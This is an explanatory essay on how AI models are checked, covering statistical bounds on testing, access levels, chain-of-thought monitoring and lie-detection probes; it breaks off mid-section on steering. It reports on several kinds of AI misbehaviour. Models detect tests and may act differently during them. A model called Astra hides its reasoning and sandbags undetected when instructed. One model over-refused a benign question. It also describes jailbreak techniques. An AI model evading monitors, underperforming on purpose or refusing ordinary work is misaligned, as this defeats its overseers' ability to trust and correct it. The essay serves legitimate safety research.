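# Black-box and white-box methods for checking AI models, and how much partial interpretability helps alignment

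## Two ways of checking an AI model

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want them to do. Evidence that a particular system is aligned can come from black-box or white-box methods. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator sends in a prompt, reads the answer and scores it. White-box methods use information about how the model produces its outputs, such as the numbers it computes on the way to an answer or the training history behind them. Black-box tests currently supply most of the evidence. Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model. Those evaluations mostly consist of scored answers to difficult prompts.

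Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers mean, has so far produced partial results. A researcher may be able to detect one concept inside a model, or trace one behaviour through part of the network, without understanding the rest of the computation. Whether such results help with alignment depends on what researchers cannot learn from behavioural testing, and whether they can learn it from a partial view of the model's internals.

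### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each input token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer changes each token's vector h to h + f(h), where f also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

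The numbers that the layers produce are called activations, and they change with the prompt. Weights are the numbers that define f in each layer, mostly the entries of large matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to make the desired output more probable. Because developers don't choose the weights by hand, they can read every number in the model and still not know why it gives the answers it does.

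### What the evidence has to show

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten tokens. Testers see only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model could receive, but they want to make claims about the rest. Resolution, a nonprofit that the researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues launched in 2026, wants principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in situations developers control will carry over to situations they cannot easily control, such as long real-world tasks.

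A model is hard to check by testing if it could gain by behaving differently during tests. Suppose training has left a model with an aim that its developers did not intend, and that it will be deployed only if it passes the tests. The model then has a reason to pass, and an aligned model would pass too. If both give the same answers on a test, an evaluator cannot use that test to distinguish them, even by repeating it many times.

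### What a clean record establishes

Leave that case aside for a moment and take a model with no such strategy, which simply fails on a fixed share p of inputs. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

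Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper addressed particularly to surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. It warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests do not establish that. Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when a model is used heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At the upper bound, a million queries would produce about 300 failures.

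Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, defends benchmarks against the charge that they are close to worthless, and for common harms the defence is sound. If a harm appears in 1% of answers, a run of 299 prompts with no harmful answers is enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Benchmarks are less informative about rare harms. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model does harm once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the worse hypothesis as under the better one, so the evaluator should still give the worse one a probability of about 43%. When the worse rate is double the better one, as here, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds on the worse hypothesis if its rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular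 catastrophic harm is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a procedure draws out harm from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. One trial that produces no harm then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The same argument applies if the procedure is white-box.

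### When deployment differs from the tests

The 3/n bound depends on two conditions that evaluators of AI models rarely meet. The first is that the number of tests is fixed in advance, since the bound is invalid if a tester keeps going until the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) removes this condition by giving an upper bound on the chance of a failure not seen before that is updated as results come in and stays valid whenever the tester stops.

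The other requirement is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in deployment. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* can correct only for known differences between the two. For example, if coding questions make up a tenth of the tests but half of the real traffic, a statistician can give them more weight. Weighting can't correct for kinds of input that the tests left out, including those nobody thought of.

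In June 2026, Irving described an example from his time at Google DeepMind to Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Around 2022, his team had a model called Sparrow, trained mainly to answer factual questions, that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on some poetry, it still avoided racist statements when answering factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems. Testing it on ten thousand factual questions and finding no racist answers would have put a tight upper bound on how often it answered such questions with racist statements, but not on how often it wrote racist poems.

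Reed objected that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a far more capable one would surely apply a rule against racism to poetry too. Irving replied that current models still sometimes generalise badly, and said that one of Anthropic's Claude models had recently treated his question about a rental contract as something like a cyberattack. This anecdote is weak evidence that capable models generalise dangerously, because the model erred on the side of caution. Irving's stronger point is that all the data developers have comes from models at or below roughly human level, while they want to draw conclusions about models above it, and they have no test inputs from the right distribution for that step.

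Attackers make matters worse because they choose the input on which the model does worst instead of sampling at random, so an average failure rate offers little reassurance against them. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (March 2026), the host remarks that the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose job is to attack models before criminals do, has never failed to break a model's safeguards.

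### When the model recognises the test

If a model has something to gain by behaving differently in tests and can tell tests from real use, the test can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

Current models can often tell whether they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The "real" records came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic,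 so the exact figures deserve some caution.

These models were answering a direct question. It is harder to measure whether they mention being tested when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's own report that Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected it was being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues treat such statements as a lower bound on how often models detect a test, because a model can detect one without writing that it has. Models that do not reason in writing mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour does not obviously suggest that they are unaware of it.

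A model's recognition of tests matters for safety only if its behaviour changes with it, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, rightly treats that as a separate question. Li and colleagues point to some evidence that behaviour does change. In several experiments, safety-relevant behaviour shifted when researchers strengthened or removed the internal signals of test recognition. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that reduced the covert behaviour testers observed but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have been better detection of tests.

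If a model acts on its recognition that it is being tested, the 3/n formula bounds only its failure rate under test. The number of tests is also misleading. If the model settles on one policy of behaving well because it is being tested, and applies it throughout, then 10,000 clean results are close to a single observation repeated 10,000 times. Kaur states formally that when every result passes through one such decision, the results together can carry no more information about the model's safety than the decision does.

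### Looking inside

The case for white-box methods starts with the fact that a model has the same weights in testing and in deployment. If a model will behave badly once it concludes that nobody is checking, whatever produces that behaviour is already in the weights during testing, even if no test triggers it, and an inspection might find it. The experiments on test recognition are a small example, since researchers could read and alter a signal that the model's answers did not show. Internal access may also help researchers find inputs that cause bad behaviour. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, describes a model that looks fine on the tested problems but would misbehave on some nearby input. The speaker thinks that finding such inputs efficiently seems to require white-box search tools.

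Irving doubts that a model's written reasoning shows what happens inside it. The model may reach an answer using heuristics that it never writes down and, when asked why, produce a convincing rationalisation, much as people do.

Partial interpretability can miss important problems. A detector for one concept won't catch harm that arises in another way. Activations show only the computation that the current input triggers, so they don't reveal mechanisms that stay inactive during the tests. Finding those mechanisms in the weights would require a much better understanding of the network. Researchers also have to fit their detectors to examples they already have, so a detector can fail under the same change in inputs that made the behavioural tests unreliable.

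White-box and black-box checks may fail on the same models, so it would be a mistake to multiply their miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad models would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they failed on the same models. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that today's practical measures, including white-box detectors, could all fail for the same underlying reason, and that he does not expect them to deliver many "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on).

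How much this should worry anyone depends on what kind of problem alignment is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of a talk that Irving gave in October 2025, describes two extremes. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit every gap in their oversight, and a partial solution is dangerous because it creates false confidence. In "Basinland", training tends to correct the remaining flaws in a model that is nearly good, and several partial solutions can combine into one that works. Partial interpretability looks much more useful in Basinland, but Irving says nobody knows which extreme is closer to the truth.

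In his March 2026 interview, he said that high confidence probably cannot come from a method like debate alone, and would take debate or something similar plus "some white box component". In debate, AI systems argue over an answer and a judge's verdict decides the reward. He named several candidates for the white-box component, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the network's computation. He said that none of them had fully succeeded, and that when one is combined with debate, "we don't quite know how the two things interact".

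Lau describes roughly how black-box and white-box methods could work together. Debate provides a training signal for tasks too complex for a human to check directly, but it works from outputs, so a model might learn the intended behaviour unreliably or pick up a shortcut that fails later. White-box methods might catch some of those failures, but they need someone to judge which behaviour is good and which is bad. A deception detector, for example, is only as sound as the judgement about which examples were deceptive. If researchers could work out exactly which failures debate leaves open, white-box methods would have to catch only those, and a partial understanding of the network might be enough.

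## Where black-box methods end and white-box methods begin

"Black-box" and "white-box" describe what a checker has access to, though people often use the words as if they also described how much the checker understands. A checker can have complete access and very little understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will, but who would still need a theory of the weather to explain a storm.

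Black-box and white-box methods differ in how much access to the model they need, though the boundary between them is blurred. How much of the model's computation a method explains is a separate matter.

### What the checker has access to

Auditors commonly use the categories in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The terms black-, grey- and white-box come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the replies, and outside audits of leading systems relied mainly on this at the time. Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information. White-box access lets the auditor see the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. The paper adds "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights, and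 "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers a rough way to rank the strength of an auditor's access by how close it brings them to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

An auditor who can only send text to a product and read its replies can run test sets and write attacks by hand, but can't study the product's parts separately. If the product refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, which is too strong because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

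The next step up is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Outsiders often can't see it. As of May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI returned only a summary and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and nothing was the default for its Mythos and Fable models. Professional evaluators also get uneven access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes a three-day test by Apollo Research, which could see the CoT for two days. Apollo had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the CoT of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

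A tester who can see a model's output probabilities can read the probability of a rare answer from a single run. With sampling alone, the tester would need about 300 runs without that answer to show that its probability is below 1%, by the rule of three. An attacker can also use the probabilities to see whether a change to the prompt has made a harmful reply more likely, even while the model still refuses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, a network that returns probabilities, from the system around it, which returns text. The probabilities are an output of the model but an internal detail of the system, so whether reading them counts as looking inside the box depends on which of the two is treated as the box.

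Prefilling, which means writing the opening words of a model's reply, is another small addition to text access. A checker can begin the reply by agreeing to a request the model would normally refuse, then see from the rest whether the refusal depended on how the reply began.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of chosen examples, lets a checker search for abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The checker doesn't need to see the model's weights. OpenAI, for example, has offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an online interface. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the checker can learn that an ability is within reach of a little more training, but not how often the original model would use it.

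Activations let a checker look for a concept while the model is working, and alter the activations to see what happens. Gradients show how fast and in which direction an output would change if each input or internal number changed slightly. An attacker can use them to find which pixels to alter to fool an image classifier. Text comes in separate tokens, which makes the search harder, but gradients can still help the attacker choose which tokens to swap. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers would be unlikely to try them. Some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such a search on an open model.

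With access to a model's weights, a checker can look for mechanisms that no test prompt has activated. Having a copy of the weights matters less than one might expect. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, full white-box access differs from de facto white-box access only in letting the checker copy the parameters. They add that building an interface both secure and flexible enough for de facto access was still an open problem.

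Training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) show where a trait came from. Audits of widely used training sets have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Checkpoints can show when a trait appeared. For example, OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its own chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Casper and colleagues treat training history separately from white-box access. This distinction is useful because an auditor may receive a developer's documents without being able to query the model.

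### How much the checker understands

At the lowest level, a checker can find a pattern in the activations that tracks one concept, such as whether a statement is false, while the rest of the network remains unexplained.

The next level is a dictionary of concepts. A trained network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. The method assumes that concepts correspond to directions and that only a few are active at once. If either assumption fails for a concept, the dictionary may miss or distort it. UK AISI's research agenda *Interpretability* mentions that the pressure to keep few directions active can leave "holes", where a direction stays inactive although its concept is present. A dictionary also reveals little about how the model combines its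 concepts.

A circuit describes how parts of the network work together to carry out one behaviour. Such a description can match the model's outputs without matching how the model computes them. For example, two programs can both add the numbers from 1 to n, one by looping through them and the other by computing n(n + 1)/2, and no test of their outputs would tell them apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. An explanation that is only behaviourally faithful can be wrong on inputs where nobody has compared it with the model.

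A complete account would explain everything the network does, and nobody has one for a large language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that interpretation always takes place at some chosen level of precision. An explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a looser account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

### Hubinger's tech tree

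In 2022 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a different ordering in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He asked what a tool could establish, and under how much pressure. Best-case transparency means picking a part of the model and understanding it, for example showing that a particular neuron detects cats. Worst-case transparency means settling whether the model contains a cat detector anywhere. The tree also separates tools that inspect a finished model from tools that explain how training produced it, and from tools that keep working when developers train the model on the tool's own verdicts. Finally, it separates ordinary models from deceptive ones, which look aligned because they are playing along with training. Hubinger numbered eight levels, roughly from easiest to hardest:

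| | Inspect the finished model | Explain the training process | Survive training on the tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worst case, model not deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Worst case, model deceptive | no separate level | 7 | 8 |

He left one cell empty because he suspected that we can understand a deceptive model's worst-case properties only by understanding how training produced it.

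Detectors, dictionaries and circuits mostly belong in the top row. Even a dictionary with a million entries is a best-case tool if it could be missing the dangerous concept. Safety claims tend to belong in the lower rows, because they are claims that something is absent from the whole model. A worst-case tool could, however, rule out one kind of mechanism throughout the network without explaining the rest. That possibility is important for partial interpretability, though in 2022 Hubinger found very little progress towards it.

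The middle row has a gap because tools at levels 4 and 5 work only if the model is not deceptive, and they can't establish whether it is. Hubinger proposes getting around this with level 6, where developers could use a tool early in training to remove something that deception requires, before a deceptive model has formed.

### Probes and guided searches

A linear probe is a white-box method because it requires access to a model's activations. But it is a classifier fitted to labelled examples, and it gives a score without a reason. The person using it is therefore in much the same position as a black-box tester, except that the readings come from a middle layer. For instance, UK AISI asks whether a probe meant to track what the model believes might instead track what the model thinks the user believes.

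Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and a researcher must be able to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as having it by adding that information to the activations. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Establishing the other two requires altering the activations.

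A search guided by activations uses white-box access to find failures that can be confirmed with black-box access. For example, a researcher with a detector for some suspicious internal state can optimise a prompt to activate it as strongly as possible, then give the prompt to an ordinary copy of the model and read the reply. If the model misbehaves, anyone can reproduce the failure from the text alone, even if the detector wasn't measuring what the researcher thought. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the detector or the optimiser may have missed a failure. UK AISI hopes that methods of this sort could help find bad contexts, which are inputs that would make an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave.

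### Chain of thought

Chain of thought is the hardest case to classify. It is plain text, but people read it as evidence about the computation behind an answer. We can expect it to provide some evidence, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. For long calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation.

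*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the writing must be readable, and it must match the model's computation. A monitor must also catch the harm that appears in the text, and catch more than it would from the model's actions alone.

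Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that meeting the first condition is mostly enough to meet the third. On their view, a CoT misleads when the model could have answered without it and writes a rationalisation afterwards. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) present evidence against this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave open models hard classification tasks, including medical diagnoses, with and without some attribute of the case. They counted the CoT as necessary when a model made to answer immediately had less than a 1% probability of giving the target answer.

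To see how they measured hidden influence, suppose a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when the record states the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. Assume that the model can do without the attribute no more often when the record includes it than when it doesn't. Then the attribute influenced at least

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

of the correct answers, and a CoT that reports the main influences should mention it at least that often. In the real diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers with a necessary CoT, and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either.

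This can happen because a model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. It might write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then let the patient's age change the answer in a single step that it never writes down. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is meant to detect. Their tasks were harmless, and the method gives rates over many runs without identifying which runs are affected, so the figures don't apply directly to misbehaviour by the strongest models.

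Models can do increasingly long tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measures task length by how long a human would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time with no CoT. That length had doubled roughly every year for six years and passed 3 minutes with GPT-5.5. The paper's median forecast was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. Astra may already have reached the 2030 level. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's safety report, relays a UK AISI estimate of about 30 minutes on mathematics. However, the two tests differ, and UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

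OpenAI itself reported in September 2026 that Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models. When a monitor could read only the CoT, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length. It remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions involving a patient's opinion. In those tests, OpenAI had made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the CoT gave a reason that looked independent of the change, much as in the diagnosis experiments.

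Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

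When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test without revealing it, Astra could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch this. Sabotage was easier to catch because it involves actions. A sensitive monitor that saw both the chain of thought and the actions caught almost all of it. Deliberate underperformance leaves no such evidence, since a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better.

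OpenAI is somewhat reassured that it found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no CoT. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a conspirator whose notebook the police read can still use it for train schedules. The objection is a good one, because a model could write out the innocuous parts of a harmful task and leave out the incriminating part. Bürger and colleagues found that influences can go unwritten in this way, although their models had no instruction to hide anything.

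The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not reward or penalise the content of the CoT to any significant degree, and says architectural changes do not explain the rise in control. It points to a correlation with Astra's greater ability to work without a CoT. According to the commentary, the drop is too large to be explained by growing capability alone. The press has reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written tokens. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

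Other developers report similar trouble. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but still legible, and Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos-class models. Their review of disclosures up to mid-October 2026 found no developer that reports on all five conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs auditing techniques that go beyond the CoT, and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

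CoT monitoring is therefore close to reading ordinary text on the access scale. Its position on the other scale varies with the task, because a CoT may describe most of the computation or omit the part that determined the answer. The table lists it with the other methods.

| Method | Access it needs | Understanding it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Test set or hand-written attack | Text | None |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Text, including the written reasoning | An account in words that may omit real influences |
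| Attack guided by probabilities | Output probabilities | None |
| Prefilled answer | Control over the start of the reply | None |
| Search for suppressed abilities | Fine-tuning | None |
| Gradient-based attack | Gradients | None |
| Linear probe | Activations | One concept, without how the model uses it |
| Search guided by a detector | Activations and gradients to find the input, text to confirm it | One concept at most |
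| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A dictionary of concepts |
| Circuit analysis | Activations and usually weights | One behaviour |
| Complete account | Weights | The whole network, at a chosen precision |
| Audit of training data | Training data | None of the computation, but possible sources of a flaw |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Weights saved during training | When a trait appeared; more if combined with another method |

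## Reading single concepts from a model's internals

A detector for a single concept is the smallest piece of interpretability that might be useful on its own. If a company could tell from a model's activations that an answer was a lie, it could check every answer without understanding anything else about the network. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which needs labelled examples. Other methods look for concepts that nobody has labelled, or try to describe activations in words.

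### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for lies, a researcher first collects answers that she can confidently label 1 for a lie or 0 for an honest answer. She runs the model on each one and records its activations h at one layer, often at the last token. She then fits a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, so that the score

s = sigmoid(w·h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

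comes out close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Only w and b change during fitting. The language model stays as it was.

Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and w·h measures how far the activations reach along it. The probe can work only if lies and honest answers differ along a single direction. But a perfect score on the training examples proves little. If h contains 4,000 numbers and there are 500 examples, some w will almost always separate the two groups, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe on held-out examples.

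Researchers also set a threshold score above which an answer counts as a suspected lie, commonly the score that only 1% of ordinary honest answers exceed. Finally, they test the probe on new data, preferably with different topics and wording from the training examples, because it will be used on unfamiliar material.

Probes add almost no compute, since the model has to compute h anyway. Google already uses them in production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which thanks a team at the company for adding them.

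### A probe for lies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research built a well-known probe for lies, described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on statements of fact that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words from each statement and fitted the probe to the activations at the last five remaining tokens. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's output over all the answer's tokens. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers.

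Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at UK AISI and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration answers, although the probe judges whole answers. When they set the threshold using whole-answer scores, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. It is still useful at that rate, but it misses more than one lie in four, while the original figure implied at most one in 25.

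They then tested the method on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. Each model answered trivia questions that it could get right under a neutral prompt, this time with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. They scored the method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe and the three other detectors in the study all did better on more capable models, which suggests that lies told on instruction do not become harder to detect as models improve.

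Lies that come from training are much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One assumes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but when the user asks, it denies having any information about their gender. On these models, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, so part of the failure came from the threshold. But someone looking for unknown lies has no labelled examples for resetting the threshold.

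Cooney and colleagues had more success with their own probe. They asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. This probe scored 0.65 on the model organisms and 0.85 on models prompted to keep the user's gender secret, which suggests that fine-tuning itself weakened the probe. The Apollo probe did poorly in both cases, so it had never learned to recognise this sort of lie. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but with an unfair advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

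### When lies are rare

Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of lies, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest answers, and 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie. For every 1,000 answers it will raise on average

0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 999 ≈ 10.9

alarms, of which about one is a lie. Someone who reads the flagged answers will find that 91% of them are honest. If 1 answer in 10 were a lie, the same probe would raise about 104 alarms and 91% of them would be real. To make half the alarms real at the lower rate, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 1% to less than 0.1%.

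How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged answers. If they go to a slower, more expensive check, the probe has reduced the number of answers to check from 1,000 to 11 while still catching most of the lies. But if the developer punishes the model for every flagged answer, most of the punished answers will not be lies.

An auditor might want to know only whether the model lies at all. A completely honest model would trigger 10 alarms per 1,000 answers, and the model that lies once in 1,000 answers would trigger 10.9. The auditor would need about 45,000 answers for the expected counts to differ by two standard deviations, and would also need to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If that rate were 1.1% on the real traffic instead of 1%, the honest model would trigger 11 alarms per 1,000 answers, slightly more than the auditor would expect from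 the lying model.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they give auditors a moderately useful clue to combine with others, from a strong hope, that they could support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G". They conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach but the weak one is still plausible. On GLM 5.1, one of the open models, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 even on prompted lies.

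### What the probe has learned to detect

If every lie in the training set is a false statement and every honest answer is true, a probe that detects falsehood will get a perfect score on that set. But it will flag honest mistakes and miss true statements that the model uses to mislead someone. A probe may also detect the user's beliefs, the topic, or the wording of the prompt that produced the lies.

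*Rift* (2026) describes a probe for telling lies from honest answers in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 12 facts from each of geography, science and history. The probe was trained on one subject and tested on the other two. But every prompt for a lie opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this template instead of the lie. Changing the subject can't reveal the problem, because the template stays the same. A better test would train the probe on one way of producing lies and test it on another.

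*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompts used for their training examples, far more than to the choice of layer or dataset. The best general-purpose probe improved AUROC over the baseline by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the best probe for each type of deception was picked in hindsight. This suggests that there may be no single "lying" direction, and that developers should decide which kind of deception they are worried about before building a probe.

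More powerful detectors also generalise poorly. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Being restricted to a single direction is therefore not the only reason detectors fail to generalise.

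Broader training data can fix some failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained in the usual way were fragile when the style of the text changed, and seemed to get worse as models grew. After he added varied styles to the training data, mean AUROC on unseen styles was about 0.98 for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. But a new reason for lying is a bigger change than a new style. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied deception data, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

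It is also hard to label a model's statements as deceptive or honest. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the confidently labeled examples they would need to evaluate a detector. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One older model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations.

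The researchers' own models acted on the intended gender in 60% of new situations for one base model and 78% for its successor, which is better evidence of a real belief. But the method is partly circular. Researchers must already have some way to detect a lie to prove that a model is lying, so the test leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

A probe should also outperform a reader who sees only the text. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection project, was surprised by how well a small trusted model could judge transcripts from much larger ones. The small model could compare an answer with its own knowledge and use the whole conversation, which a probe cannot do.

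### Testing a direction by steering

Even a probe that generalises well leaves open whether the model uses the concept. Steering tests this. The researcher takes a direction v, adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running,

h → h + αv,

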